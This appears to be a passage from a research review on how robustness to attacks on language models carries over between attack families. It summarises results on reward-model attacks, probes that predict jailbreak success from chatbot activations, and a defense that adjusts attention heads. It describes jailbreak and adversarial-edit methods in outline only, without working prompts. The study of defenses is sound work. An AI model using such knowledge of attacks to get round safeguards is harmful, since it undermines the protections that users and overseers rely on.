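The families of attack partly overlap. Training the reward model on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of simple edits by almost 20 points. Training it on inserted text helped against both simple edits and gradient-guided swaps, slightly more than embedding perturbation did. This is hard to explain if insertions exploit an unrelated weakness. But training the reranker on inserted text made both simple edits and gradient-guided swaps slightly more successful.

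None of these models has to refuse anything, so jailbreaks have to be studied separately. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a chatbot's internal activations whether an attempt would succeed. For methods included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five chatbots and over 80% on three. For a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Mistral's model was an exception.

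Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. That is plausible, but a probe may also learn which attack templates tend to work without learning why they work. Such a probe would fail on a new template even if the mechanism were the same.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides evidence that neither separate weaknesses nor narrow prompts fully explain why robustness carries over only in part. This defense learns which of a chatbot's attention heads to adjust and by how much. Trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and 96.6% when the training data also included GCG suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. Training on GCG suffixes alone gave 97.2%, and on human-written jailbreaks alone 98.3%. An average can hide one attack that works well, as inpainting did against CAT. Still, if every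 family of attack needed its own training examples, the defense trained on plain requests should have done much worse.
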